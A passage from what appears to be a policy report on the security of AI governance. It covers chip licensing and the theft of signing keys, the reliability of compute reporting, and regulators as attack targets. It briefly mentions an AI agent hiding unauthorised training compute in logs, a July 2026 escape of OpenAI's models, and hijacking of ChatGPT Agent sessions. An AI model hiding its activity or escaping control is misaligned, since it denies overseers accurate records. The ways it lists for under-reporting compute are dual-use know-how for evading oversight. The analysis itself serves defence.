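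The registry would remain a valuable target even then. A list of where every exported AI chip is and who uses it would help a foreign intelligence service choose which data centres to attack, and could show a smuggler which sites inspectors have not visited.

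## Stolen signing keys and chips that obey signed commands

Finding a smuggled chip does not stop it from working. Some proposals would therefore make chips run only with a current licence, which a regulator signs and can refuse to renew. Without a renewal, a smuggled chip would stop working within days or weeks, wherever it was. But every chip would accept any licence signed with the regulator's key, so the system would work only while the regulator controlled who could use that key.

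Any root of trust concentrates risk. If a chip maker signs the firmware for 5 million chips with one key, someone who steals that key can sign malicious firmware that all 5 million chips will accept as genuine. Extracting the key of a single chip only lets an attacker impersonate that chip. The maker's key is therefore worth far more effort to an attacker, and copying it leaves no trace on the chips.

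### How signing keys have failed

Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant, contained drivers, the programs through which an operating system controls hardware. To avoid suspicion, according to Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier*, its makers signed the drivers with keys belonging to two Taiwanese hardware companies, Realtek and JMicron. The security company ESET (2010) found the same JMicron certificate on JMicron's own drivers and concluded that someone had stolen it.

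A timeline from UT Austin dates the first driver with Realtek's signature to 25 January 2010. An antivirus company in Belarus reported the malware on 17 June. VeriSign, which had issued Realtek's certificate, revoked it on 16 July, and a driver with JMicron's signature turned up the next day.

The antivirus company Kaspersky had thought it infeasible to revoke Realtek's certificate, because so much genuine Realtek software would stop working. When VeriSign did revoke it, the effect was much weaker. Kaspersky's *Stuxnet signed certificates frequently asked questions* explains that the malicious driver still loaded without any warning, and that revocation only kept the thieves from signing more malware.

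DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority, a company whose signature browsers accept as proof that a website is genuine. In 2011 an intruder used its systems to issue 531 false certificates for 344 domain names, according to IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands*. The intrusion went unnoticed for more than a month, although an independent auditor checked the company every year, as ENISA's *Operation Black Tulip* points out.

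DigiNotar revoked false certificates in batches during July but missed one for google.com, according to CRN's *300,000 Iranian IP Addresses Compromised In DigiNotar SSL Hack*. SANS Internet Storm Center's *DigiNotar audit* reports that this certificate was in use from 4 August until it was revoked on 29 August. In that period, requests to check it came from about 300,000 internet addresses, over 99% of them in Iran. The certificate could have let someone read these users' Gmail. De Tomas Colatin's *DigiNotar (2011)* reports that browser makers blocked all DigiNotar certificates because nobody could identify every false one, and that the company went bankrupt.

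In 2023, a hacking group linked to China, which Microsoft calls Storm-0558, used a Microsoft signing key to read email at 22 organisations, including the US State and Commerce departments. Microsoft had made the key in 2016 for consumer accounts, but a flaw in its checks let the hackers use it to get into government accounts too. A US government review board found in 2024 that Microsoft should have retired the key in 2021. The company had stopped replacing such keys after a replacement contributed to an outage, and it still did not know how the hackers had obtained this one.

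In 2024 the firmware security company Binarly revealed that computer makers had shipped hundreds of products with a sample key marked "DO NOT TRUST". Binarly named the mistake PKfail. Someone had already published the matching private key online.

| Case | What attackers could obtain | How long it went unnoticed | What it made possible | How revocation went |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet (2010) | Driver-signing keys of Realtek and JMicron | Nearly five months after the first signed driver | Passing off malware as a hardware maker's software | It stopped new signatures, but signed malware still ran |
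| RSA SecurID (2011) | Secret data behind login tokens | RSA noticed the intrusion in progress | An attack on the arms maker Lockheed Martin | RSA offered replacements, with about 40 million tokens in use |
| DigiNotar (2011) | Use of its signing systems | Over a month | Impersonating websites | Browser makers blocked all its certificates |
| Nvidia (2022) | Two code-signing keys with expired certificates | Unknown, but the thieves soon published them | Signing malware that Windows could still accept | Expiry had not helped, so users had to block the signatures |
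| MSI (2023) | Firmware keys for many computer models | Unknown | Signing malicious start-up software | Impossible on existing machines where hardware fixed the key |
| Storm-0558 (2023) | Microsoft's consumer signing key | About a month after the email theft began | Reading government email | Microsoft replaced the key within two weeks of the warning |
| PKfail (2024) | A sample key left in finished products | About a year and a half after it appeared online | Approving malicious start-up software | Each maker had to issue an update |
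| SharePoint (2025) | Keys of individual Microsoft SharePoint servers | Under two weeks | Keeping access after the owner had fixed the original flaw | Each owner had to replace its own keys |

Revoking a stolen key worked best where one company ran the computers that checked the signatures, as Microsoft did in 2023. MSI, a Taiwanese computer maker, could not make the machines it had sold reject the stolen key, because they check part of their start-up software against a key fingerprint fixed in the hardware. AI chips in other people's data centres are more like MSI's machines than Microsoft's. The chips' owners may also prefer a stolen key to keep working.

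### How a chip licence works

O’Gara and colleagues divide a licensing system into a licence, a meter that counts the chip's work, and a way to slow or stop the chip when the licence runs out. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a simple version called offline licensing, which a firmware update could add to some chips already in use.

Each licence is a small file that is valid for one chip, has its own number and allows a certain amount of use, measured in clock cycles (the ticks that pace a processor). Petrie's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last about a week on a chip running at 1.7 GHz. When the chip starts, it checks that the licence is for that chip, that the licence number is higher than any it has already used, and that the signature matches the regulator's public key. It then records the number, so that nobody can use the licence twice,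 and counts down the cycles as it works. When the count reaches zero, the chip stops until the owner supplies another licence.

The regulator's public key is part of the firmware, which the chip maker signs. Both the regulator's and the maker's signing keys therefore need protection. A thief can use the regulator's key to forge licences, or the maker's key to sign firmware that doesn't check for them.

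In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposes moving the check into the chip's circuitry. Thousands of small circuits spread across the chip would each control an essential part, such as one that does additions. Each circuit would generate a random number, accept only a licence signed for that number, and block its part of the chip when the licence's allowance runs out. Petrie estimates that 10,000 such circuits would take up about 0.5% of an Nvidia H100.

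To tamper with such a chip, an owner would have to disable most of the circuits without damaging the rest. In the main design the circuits store only a public key, so taking the chip apart wouldn't reveal the key needed to sign a licence. Having many circuits doesn't help if someone steals the regulator's signing key, because the thief can sign a valid licence for each circuit's random number.

Both designs stop a chip by withholding permission. A signed "off" command would be less reliable, because the owner controls what information reaches the chip and can block the command, as *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) explains. Withholding permission need not shut the chip down completely. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a RAND proposal in which an unlicensed chip falls to 1% of normal performance, so a smuggler with 100,000 chips would have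 the equivalent of about 1,000.

Companies already sell something similar. Intel On Demand customers must buy licences to unlock some of their processors' functions, and CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) notes that some firms' operating licences allow them to deactivate chip features remotely. Petrie estimated in 2024 that firmware licensing could be ready within a year and a hardware version in two to four years. The firmware version would still be vulnerable to physical attacks, though he thought these might be hard to repeat on thousands of chips.

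Representative Bill Foster has said he will introduce a bill in 2027 that would require advanced processors to have a licence to operate and to check it before connecting, according to Infobae. Reuters had earlier reported his plan for a bill to keep unlicensed chips from starting up. The Chip Security Act, by contrast, would only show where chips are. The security of Foster's licensing scheme would depend heavily on who signs the licences and how long each one lasts.

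### Forged licences and mass shutdowns

Anyone who steals the regulator's signing key can issue licences to forbidden users. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes licensing as a way to pause AI development, calls forged licences a major enforcement risk. Forging 50,000 licences takes little more effort than forging one. The regulator may not notice, because chips with forged licences never have to contact it.

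The theft of a signing key could leave a government worse off than if it had never adopted licensing. Petrie suggests that licensing might let chip makers sell to customers whom export controls would otherwise exclude. If a government allowed those sales and someone then stole the key, the customers would have the chips and the government could no longer switch them off.

An attacker could also disable lawful chips on a large scale without stealing the regulator's key. Destroying every copy of the key would eventually stop all the chips, permanently if they could not accept a replacement key. Taking the licensing service offline would stop them temporarily. Stealing the key is not the obvious way to disable chips in Petrie's designs, because they have no off command for a thief to sign. A thief with the chip maker's key could instead sign harmful firmware, though owners would still have to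 install it.

If each licence lasts seven days and expiry dates are spread evenly over the week, about 43% of the chips stop when the regulator cannot issue licences for three days. If owners hold a spare licence for each chip, none stops for the first seven days. But the spares would also let a developer continue a dangerous training run for an extra week after the regulator decided to halt it. Petrie's 2024 paper treats stockpiled licences as a form of evasion, while his 2025 paper recommends licences that last long enough, perhaps days, to keep chips running through a network failure.

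Power cuts make the availability problem worse. In the 2025 design, a chip's allowance returns to zero whenever it loses power, so a data centre that restarted during the outage would need new licences at once. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests always allowing a basic set of safe actions, which would limit the damage. Those actions would have to keep a hospital's systems running without being useful for forbidden training.

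A smuggler has a strong incentive to forge licences but would gain little from shutting down other people's chips. A state in a serious conflict may prefer to shut down its opponent's chips, particularly if much of the opponent's economy runs on licensed ones.

### The dispute over backdoors

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for chip tracking and American experts' claims that Nvidia could already track its chips and shut them down remotely. It published no technical evidence.

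Nvidia denied this, and within a week it published a statement in which its security chief, David Reber, promised "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." Reber argued that a built-in kill switch would be a permanent flaw that owners couldn't control and that would invite attackers. He compared the idea to the Clipper Chip, an American encryption device from the 1990s with a built-in way for government officials to read private data. CNAS, which supports research on governance features in chips, also treats the Clipper Chip as a warning because of that built-in access.

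The Center for AI Safety Action Fund answers that the Chip Security Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches. The clause it quotes is weaker and only bars anyone from interpreting the act as requiring them. Foster's planned bill would require something close to a kill switch.

Unlike the Clipper Chip's backdoor, a licence check need not give the regulator any of the owner's data, and its design can be public. But it works as a kill switch, because the regulator can stop the chip by declining to renew the licence. Reber's security objection is therefore strong against licensing, though weaker against the location checks under discussion at the time.

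Nvidia's firmware key already creates some of the danger he described, since whoever controls it could sign an update that disables chips. An owner can refuse an update, but refusing doesn't help if the chip needs a new licence every week. Nvidia has also distinguished hardware backdoors from software that the user controls. Its Fleet Intelligence tool partly fits the description of user-controlled software, because it uses an open-source program that only reads data from the server, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). But Nvidia now requires some foreign cloud providers to run the tool, which makes that description less convincing.

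### Guarding and splitting the key

Organisations usually protect a signing key with a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that signs on request but never releases the key. Petrie recommends these modules for licensing. They make the key difficult to copy, but an intruder who controls the computer that sends the requests can use the module to sign a false licence. The intruder at DigiNotar could similarly work through the company's own servers.

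The key is safer in an isolated module in a vault, where it would survive even if attackers could breach every networked system. But signing licences this way may be too slow. For one calculation, Petrie assumes a million chips with 1,000 circuits each, and two licences per circuit per day. The regulator would have to sign 2 billion licences a day, or about 23,000 per second, which almost certainly requires a networked system. Petrie's firmware version could manage with one licence per chip per week. An isolated machine could sign each week's million licences in a single batch, and staff could carry the files out on a drive. The firmware version's chip is weaker, but the design may allow better protection for the key.

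Splitting the power to sign removes the single point of failure. Suppose five regulators each hold a key and a chip runs only with signatures from three of them. A thief with two keys can't forge a licence, and two regulators can lose their keys without stopping any lawful chip. If each key has an independent 10% chance of theft over the chips' lifetime, the chance that a thief gets at least three is

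10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.9%,

compared with 10% for a single key.

This works only if the regulators are independent. If all five use the same model of security module, and there is a 2% chance of a flaw that exposes every key, the total risk rises to about 2.8%. They also need separate ways to check each request. If all five rely on one chip registry, an intruder who corrupts the registry can get genuine signatures on a licence for a smuggled chip.

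Requiring more signatures on a licence makes forgery harder but shutdown easier. If a licence needs k out of n signatures, a forger must steal k keys, while n − k + 1 missing or unwilling signers can stop the chips. When three of five signatures are required, both numbers are three. Requiring all five makes forgery hardest, but it lets any one regulator, or anyone who destroys its key, stop the chips.

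*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* mentions the opposite arrangement, in which a licence from any one of several governments is enough. This might reassure China that Washington could not switch off its chips. But no government could then stop another from licensing a dangerous training run, and a thief would need only one key. An agreement to enforce a pause would need to require several governments' signatures on each licence, so its members would have to accept that a large enough group of them could shut down their chips.

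### Logs, expiry and replacement

DigiNotar's false google.com certificate led browser makers to adopt public logs. Certificate authorities now submit website certificates to logs that anyone can search, and major browsers require proof that they have done so. Google can therefore look for certificates in its name that it never ordered. A regulator could log chip licences in the same way, publishing only the licences' fingerprints to avoid revealing how many chips each company owns.

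A thief with the regulator's key has no reason to log a forged licence, so a chip would have to reject any licence without a signed receipt from the log. The log's operator would then also have a signing key that someone could steal. Even with a receipt, somebody has to compare the log with the list of licences the regulator meant to issue.

Short-lived certificates limit how long a stolen key is useful. The regulator could keep its root key in a vault and use it only to certify working keys that each last 30 days. If someone stole a working key, the regulator would let it expire. This works well for websites, because a visitor's browser can check the date and the visitor wants to avoid false sites. A chip may not have a clock that is protected from tampering by its owner. It could count its own cycles and retire the working key after a set amount of use, but it would need secure memory to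 store the count.

Planned replacement has a similar problem. According to the Nvidia document that Petrie cites, the H100 can already revoke keys for its firmware. But an owner who has forged licences won't install an update that makes the chip reject them. Lawful owners will install the update, which helps them recover from an attack but doesn't stop smugglers.

### When the key is in the silicon

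Petrie's 2025 design fixes the regulator's public key in the circuit during manufacture, so that nobody, including the regulator, can change it. If someone steals the matching signing key, the affected chips will accept forged licences for the rest of their working lives.

Short-lived certificates and planned key replacement help a chip that obeys signed commands only if its designers built in spare public keys or a root key that can certify working keys. Neither measure restores security if that root key is stolen. Public logs also help only if the chip's circuit already requires a receipt showing that a command was logged. Guarded hardware and split signing need less preparation because they can work entirely outside the chip.

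Regulators can split a key even if the chip recognises only one public key. In RSA, suppose two regulators hold numbers d₁ and d₂ that add up to the signing key d. For a licence with fingerprint h, one computes h^d₁ and the other h^d₂. Multiplying the results modulo n gives

h^d₁ × h^d₂ = h^(d₁ + d₂) = h^d,

which is the ordinary signature, although neither regulator ever had d. Similar methods exist for three of five, and for the elliptic-curve signatures that Petrie proposes.

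The regulators can also change their shares without changing the chip. One adds a random number r to its share and the other subtracts r, so the total is still d. A thief who stole d₁ last year and steals d₂ − r today cannot combine them into the key. The regulators have to do this regularly and destroy their old shares, because changing the shares doesn't help once a thief has enough of them to sign.

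Petrie also suggests using different keys for different batches of chips. If a regulator divided 5 million chips into 50 equal batches, one stolen key would expose 100,000 chips, or 2% of the total. But a regulator that kept all 50 keys in the same security module could still lose them all in one break-in.

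## Compute reporting and whether the figures can be trusted

Compute thresholds don't require special chips, because the developer adds up the computation used in training and reports the total to the regulator. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, favours training compute as a measure partly because a developer can estimate it before training begins, when nobody can yet test the model. But the logs used to calculate the reported total are stored on the developer's own computers.

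### What developers must report

Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations counts as a systemic risk unless its developer can show otherwise. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. In its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) expects developers to estimate the number of operations before the main training run, since they have to reserve chips in advance. The notice must give this number to two significant digits and explain the method. Developers of smaller general-purpose models generally have to record their computation, training time and energy use, and hand over the record on request.

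California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its compute threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. According to the law firm Steptoe, the main duties fall on developers that, together with their affiliates, have revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework and send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk, but they don't have to send a compute figure. California therefore relies on developers to determine whether their own models exceed the threshold. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same threshold.

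President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to tell the federal government about training runs above 10²⁶ operations and about any computing cluster with a theoretical peak above 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster at that threshold, running at 40% of its peak speed, would reach 10²⁶ operations in 29 days. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### Two ways to calculate a training run

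One method starts from the model. For each token of training text, a model does about two operations per parameter to make its prediction, and about four more to work out how the parameters should change. With P parameters and D tokens, the total is roughly

C ≈ 6 × P × D.

A model with 4×10¹¹ parameters and 1.5×10¹³ training tokens therefore takes about 3.6×10²⁵ operations to train. For models that use only part of their network for each token, P includes only the parameters in use.

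The other method starts from the hardware. It multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the share of that speed they actually achieve (utilisation), and the training time in seconds. For 16,000 chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second, running at 40% utilisation for 70 days, this gives

16,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × (70 × 86,400) ≈ 3.9×10²⁵.

Erben and colleagues estimated the training compute of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in two ways. A simple formula gave 3.8×10²⁵ operations, and a detailed calculation that allowed for long texts gave 4.06×10²⁵. The results differ by about 7%, which is normal. When outsiders have to guess some of the inputs, estimates based on the model and estimates based on the hardware can differ by a factor of two.

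The hardware method reveals less about the model, so Erben and colleagues mainly recommend it for regulation. But it can't easily separate computation that counts from computation that doesn't. The EU total excludes safety tests, failed experiments and the training of a larger model whose answers the new model learns from. It includes generating private training text, even text the developer discards. Suppose the model above writes 10¹³ tokens of training text and its developer keeps the best tenth. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so this adds 8×10²⁴ operations, nearly enough to reach the EU threshold alone. A developer that counted only the text it kept would report just 8×10²³ of these operations. Engineers have little reason to keep records of deleted text, so even an honest developer can easily get this part of the total wrong.

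### Where each number comes from

| Input | Usual record | Who could alter it |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Model's configuration file and saved weights | Staff who prepare the report, though anyone with the weights can recount |
| Training tokens | Training program's counter and data logs | Anyone who can change the program or its logs, including an AI agent that runs training jobs |
| Number of chips and training time | Scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to chips | A cluster administrator, or an intruder with an administrator's access |
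| Peak speed | Chip maker's data sheet and the program's number format | Staff who misstate the format, since the data sheet is public |
| Utilisation | Monitoring software on the servers | Anyone who controls the servers or the monitoring database |

The developer can alter all of these because it owns the records and writes the report. Misstating the number format is an easy way to hide a large error. Chips typically run twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so a developer that trained in 8-bit but gave the 16-bit speed at the same utilisation would halve its reported total.

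Large clusters also produce too many logs for a regulator to read. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, some hardware fails about every 30 minutes. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators accept averages for the whole cluster. This is sensible if the developer is honest, but anyone who wants to change the result can then edit one summary instead of 100,000 logs.

### False figures from honest developers

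The laws mainly address deliberate misreporting. Erben and colleagues likewise discuss two kinds of non-compliance, developers that report too little and developers that don't report a run at all. But a developer can also unknowingly report a false figure because someone else has changed the records.

An employee who secretly uses the cluster for a private project has a reason to delete the job from the scheduler. A foreign intelligence service might do the same after using a company's chips to train its own model. An AI agent that manages training jobs may have the same permissions as the engineers it works for, and could hide computation that nobody authorised. After the escape of OpenAI's models in July 2026, a developer can't assume that an agent will leave its logs alone.

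If an intruder changed the recorded utilisation of the 70-day run from 40% to 10%, the hardware total would fall to 9.7×10²⁴, just under the EU threshold. The developer would probably notice, because it planned the run and paid for the chips. Corrupted records are more likely to go unnoticed for work that no one person plans, such as generated text, fine-tuning by several teams, or thousands of small jobs that AI agents start. These errors matter most when a model is close to the threshold.

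EU rules allow considerable room for honest error. The European Commission accepts any method that is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure "in the providers’ best judgement". A developer that honestly estimates 8×10²⁴ operations may really have used 1.04×10²⁵, and would have no reason to notify anyone. The AI Act does allow fines for negligence, so a company that left its logs unprotected might be liable for a false figure, but a regulator would first have to discover that the figure was false.

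Comparing the two calculations is an easy way to find this kind of corruption. In the example, the model method would still give 3.6×10²⁵, nearly four times the altered hardware total. To avoid discovery, an intruder would also have to change the token count, and perhaps the records of how the model was saved during training. The comparison is much weaker against the developer, which can make both sets of numbers agree. Erben and colleagues would treat a more than tenfold difference as evidence of non-compliance, but acknowledge that comparing a developer's own figures can't detect fraud.

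A developer could also send an outside auditor a cryptographic fingerprint of each day's logs, so that any later change to a log would produce a mismatch. This wouldn't help if the log was false from the start, but it would expose tampering by someone who breaks in months later. Signed counts from the chips themselves would give stronger assurance, if chip makers can fix the weaknesses that let researchers forge attestations.

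### Records outside the developer's control

A cloud company's bills are the best outside check on a developer that rents its chips. The cloud company wants to charge for every hour and the customer doesn't want to overpay, so neither can change the bill without the other objecting. A bill for the 70-day run would show 16,000 chips, which could have done at most 9.7×10²⁵ operations at full speed. Language model training usually achieves 20% to 60% of that, or between 1.9×10²⁵ and 5.8×10²⁵. If the developer reported 9×10²⁴, the implied utilisation would be 9%, which is suspiciously low. But if it reported 2×10²⁵, about half the true figure, utilisation would fall within the usual range and the bill would not clearly expose the understatement.

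The developer could also claim that the chips spent half the time on experiments or on answering customers. This would be harder to claim if the cloud company checked, because it can see some signs of what a customer is doing, such as how much data moves between chips. But the check loses most of its value when the developer and the cloud company are the same business or close partners, as they often are at the frontier. EU officials would also need help from other governments to demand records from the around 75% of data centres that are outside Europe. Erben and colleagues suggest starting with a voluntary system in which developers ask their cloud companies to confirm the figures.

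Electricity records can help check the compute figures of developers that own their data centres. If each chip, with its share of the server and cooling, draws 1.4 kW, the 70-day run uses about 38 GWh. If the developer claimed to have trained for only 18 days, to stay below 10²⁵, the power company's meter would show about 28 GWh that the claim didn't account for. But the meter can't distinguish training from other heavy use of the chips, and a switch to 8-bit numbers could double the computation with little change in power. Baker and colleagues list predicting a workload's best possible utilisation and power use as an unsolved research problem. More detailed power sensors inside data centres might narrow the error. The Commission has given energy reporting low priority among its AI Act rules for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*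 (2026).

Chip sales records show who could train a large model, but little about any particular run. A company with 100,000 chips of the kind above could do about 1.3×10²⁷ operations in a year at 40% utilisation. The 70-day run would use 3% of that, so the company could leave it out of its reports without contradicting the sales records. The records are more useful for finding a company that claims to train only small models but has bought enough chips for a huge one.

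A regulator can also test a finished model and estimate, without the developer's logs, how much computation would normally produce that level of performance. But if training methods keep improving at their past rate, a developer could truthfully report using little more than a third of the computation that a similar model needed a year before, so the test is likely to find only very large errors. It also doesn't work on a secret model, which matters if Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, is right that the EU Act can cover models that companies never release.

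These checks are most useful together. An attacker who can break into any networked system might change a developer's logs, but would also have to change the cloud company's bills and the power company's readings so that all three agree. A developer can falsify its own logs without breaking into anything, but has no easier access to the power company's records than other attackers do. Even combined, the checks would often miss a reported figure that was half the true one. They are enough to catch a company that hides most of a run, but not one that trains a model with 1.2×10²⁶ operations and reports 9.9×10²⁵ to avoid the California threshold.

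### Split training runs

A developer could split the 70-day run equally among four cloud companies, so that each would see about 9.7×10²⁴ operations, just below the EU threshold. The developer would still have to report the total, because the threshold applies to all the computation used for a model, but no single cloud company's records would contradict a lower figure.

A regulator can add the pieces together only if it knows that the four customers are the same company. This is one reason for proposals that cloud providers identify their large customers, often called know-your-customer rules after the checks banks do to prevent money laundering. A cloud company would record who owns the customer, what the customer wants the computing power for, and whether the customer meets any risk criteria. Biden's order included a basic version, which would have required American cloud companies to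 identify foreign customers training highly capable models and report them to the Commerce Department.

The weak point is the customer's identity. A developer can rent through subsidiaries or resellers, as the Chinese companies accused of distillation allegedly used resellers to reach American models. An intruder or bribed employee at the cloud company could also change the name on an account. A regulator could reduce these risks by collecting records of rentals well below the legal threshold and looking for customers who share owners, payment accounts or staff. But those records would include sensitive information about many ordinary businesses, which an intruder could steal from the regulator.

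Customer identification does little about a company or state that splits training among its own sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that several groups of perhaps 5,000 chips could together carry out a large training run, so inspectors might have to monitor even fairly small data centres. They propose compute accounting, in which each data centre keeps a register of what its chips have done and shows that they had too little time left for a forbidden run. Inspectors could check the register by repeating some of the recorded work on computers that both sides trust.

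The register would have to be very complete to rule out a hidden run. At 40% utilisation, a run of 10²⁵ operations takes about 7 million chip-hours. A data centre with 16,000 chips has 140 million chip-hours in a year, so a run of that size could be hidden if 5% of them were unaccounted for. Hiding a run of 10²⁶ operations would require half. Compute accounting is therefore much more practical for a high threshold than a low one, unless a state can spread the missing hours across many sites.

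### Enforcement so far

The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can request documents, evaluate models, order corrections and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It sent its first formal requests for information that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August.

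Some of the requests concerned safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Mondaq doesn't list training computation among the topics. A company that gives the AI Office incorrect or misleading information risks a fine, but by early December 2026, no regulator appeared to have publicly audited a reported compute figure or fined anyone over one.

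The EU threshold may change. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would soon exceed it and that the Commission had not promised an update, although experts and EU governments had asked for one. Erben and colleagues propose raising it as training runs grow, so that it covers only the 10 to 20 most advanced models. This would save regulators a lot of work but make accurate figures more important. A developer that trains a model with 10²⁷ operations would have to hide 99% of them to get below the present threshold, which any of the outside checks might reveal. If the threshold rose to 6×10²⁶, hiding 40% would be enough, and checks of cloud bills or electricity use could easily miss that.

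## AI regulators and testing institutes as targets

Regulators have to keep the compute figures, bills and customer records they collect, and testing institutes have access to models that almost nobody else outside the developer can use. An intruder who can't get into a frontier AI company may therefore try to break into the organisations that oversee it.

### What these organisations hold

AISI, the British institute, perhaps has the most dangerous access, since it tests some models before release with the developers' filters switched off. Anyone who stole its login details might also be able to use those models before release and without filters. AISI's results also show which attacks each model can carry out.

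The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, also tests models for developers and looks for flaws in their products. In September 2025 OpenAI said that CAISI had found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on a user's behalf. An attacker could have used them to take over the agent's session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed them within one business day, but until then CAISI's notes would have been valuable to attackers. A method of bypassing a model's safety training could stay useful for much longer, since the developer may have to retrain the model.

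The EU AI Office mostly collects documents. According to Mondaq, its requests of August 2026 asked developers how they protect their models against physical, human and AI-related risks. Mondaq calls such requests legally binding, though Mätzler reports that these were titled "Simple request for information". A thief who obtained a full answer would learn where the weights are, who can reach them and which defences are missing. OpenAI and Anthropic also told the European Commission about their security incidents before making them public, according to Financial Express' *Europe's stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. The Commission has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, so an intruder might look for the names of employees who have reported their employers.

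Private testers often work for several developers at once. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that a misconfigured test environment from one firm, Irregular, let both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models reach the internet. This was an accident, but someone who broke into such a firm could also affect several developers.

### Break-ins at government bodies

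The closest precedent comes from the chemical industry. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, ran a programme that required chemical plants to report their stocks of dangerous substances and how they guarded them. CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification* says the programme's online system held high-risk sites' assessments of their own weaknesses and their security plans, which covered fences, locks, alarms and computer defences. The system also held personal details of people the plants wanted checked for links to terrorism.

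On 23 January 2024 an intruder got into a remote-access device that protected this system, four days after CISA had ordered federal agencies to deal with flaws in the same product. CISA noticed the intrusion on 26 January and took the system offline. Its investigators found no sign that the intruder had got past the device or copied anything. CISA had encrypted the data and kept the keys where the intruder couldn't reach them.

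CISA noticed the break-in quickly, within three days, and the encryption seems to have worked. But it could not rule out that someone had seen the plans, and it did not write to the plants until 20 June, nearly five months later (CISA, 2024). Journalists had reported the break-in in March (The Record, *CISA confirms hackers may have accessed data from chemical facilities*). The programme had expired in July 2023 (Dark Reading, *Threat Actor May Have Accessed Sensitive Info on CISA Chemical App*), so CISA was still storing the plans six months after it had stopped regulating the plants.

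The AI Office would be in a similar position if someone stole developers' answers about security. An AI company that has revealed a weakness in its buildings or chips may need years to fix it, while a chemical plant can change its locks and alarms within weeks.

Other government bodies have lost more, or taken longer to notice.

| Body | What intruders reached | Time before anyone noticed |
|---|---|---|
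| US Office of Personnel Management (disclosed in 2015) | Background-check records on 21.5 million people | About 11 months |
| US Securities and Exchange Commission (2016) | Companies' unpublished financial results | Up to five months |
| CISA's chemical-security tool (2024) | Possibly plants' security plans | Three days |
| US Treasury (2024) | Staff computers and unclassified documents | Unclear, since a software supplier raised the alarm |
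| US National Nuclear Security Administration (2025) | A very small number of systems, according to its parent department | Days |
| European Commission's public websites (2026) | About 92 GB of compressed data, including names and emails | Five days |

The personnel files best illustrate how staff vetting can create a security risk. They described the debts, foreign contacts and personal problems of people with access to secrets, which would help an intelligence service decide whom to bribe or blackmail. Similar files on the staff of an AI company or its outside evaluators would help someone recruit an insider.

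Hackers broke into the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and stole company results that were valuable only before publication. According to the SEC's 2019 complaint, traders used the results ahead of at least 157 company announcements and made at least $4.1 million. The SEC found the intrusion in 2016 but did not learn about the possible trading until August 2017. An unpublished test result that will delay a major AI release could also be worth money to an investor, so testing institutes may have to worry about criminals as well as spies.

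The Treasury and European Commission intrusions both began at a supplier. In the European case, the intruder got a key to the Commission's cloud account through a tampered version of Trivy, a program that checks software for security flaws. The Commission had received the tampered version as a normal update, according to CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions. The intruder got the key on 19 March 2026, the Commission received its first alerts on 24 March, and a criminal group published the stolen data on 28 March. The Commission says its internal systems were unaffected, so the case is not evidence that anyone took AI Office files. Bloomberg Government's *European Commission’s Data Stolen in Hack on AWS Account* (2026) reports that another incident a few months earlier may have exposed details of Commission staff.

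The known cases since 2024 were discovered much sooner than the older ones, though a quiet intrusion by a state may still be undetected. Faster detection also does little to protect documents, which are small enough to copy in minutes. To protect them, the regulator would have to keep intruders out or, as CISA did, keep the data unreadable to anyone who gets in.

### Phishing AI policy experts

Some attackers already target people who work on AI policy. Proofpoint's *Hallucinating Credibility* (2026) describes how a China-aligned group, which the security company calls TA419, sent deceptive messages meant to obtain people's passwords (phishing). In July 2026 the group posed as Lynne Parker, a former senior White House science official, and invited American experts to join an invented "AI Policy Advisory Committee" or contribute to a Senate report on AI export controls.

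The first emails were harmless. Only people who replied received a link to a fake login page, which passed their details to Microsoft as they typed and let the group get past one-time codes as well as passwords. Help Net Security's *Chinese spies impersonate White House, Anthropic figures to phish AI policy experts* (2026) reports that in February the group had posed as a senior Anthropic employee and asked a think-tank analyst for comments on military uses of Claude.

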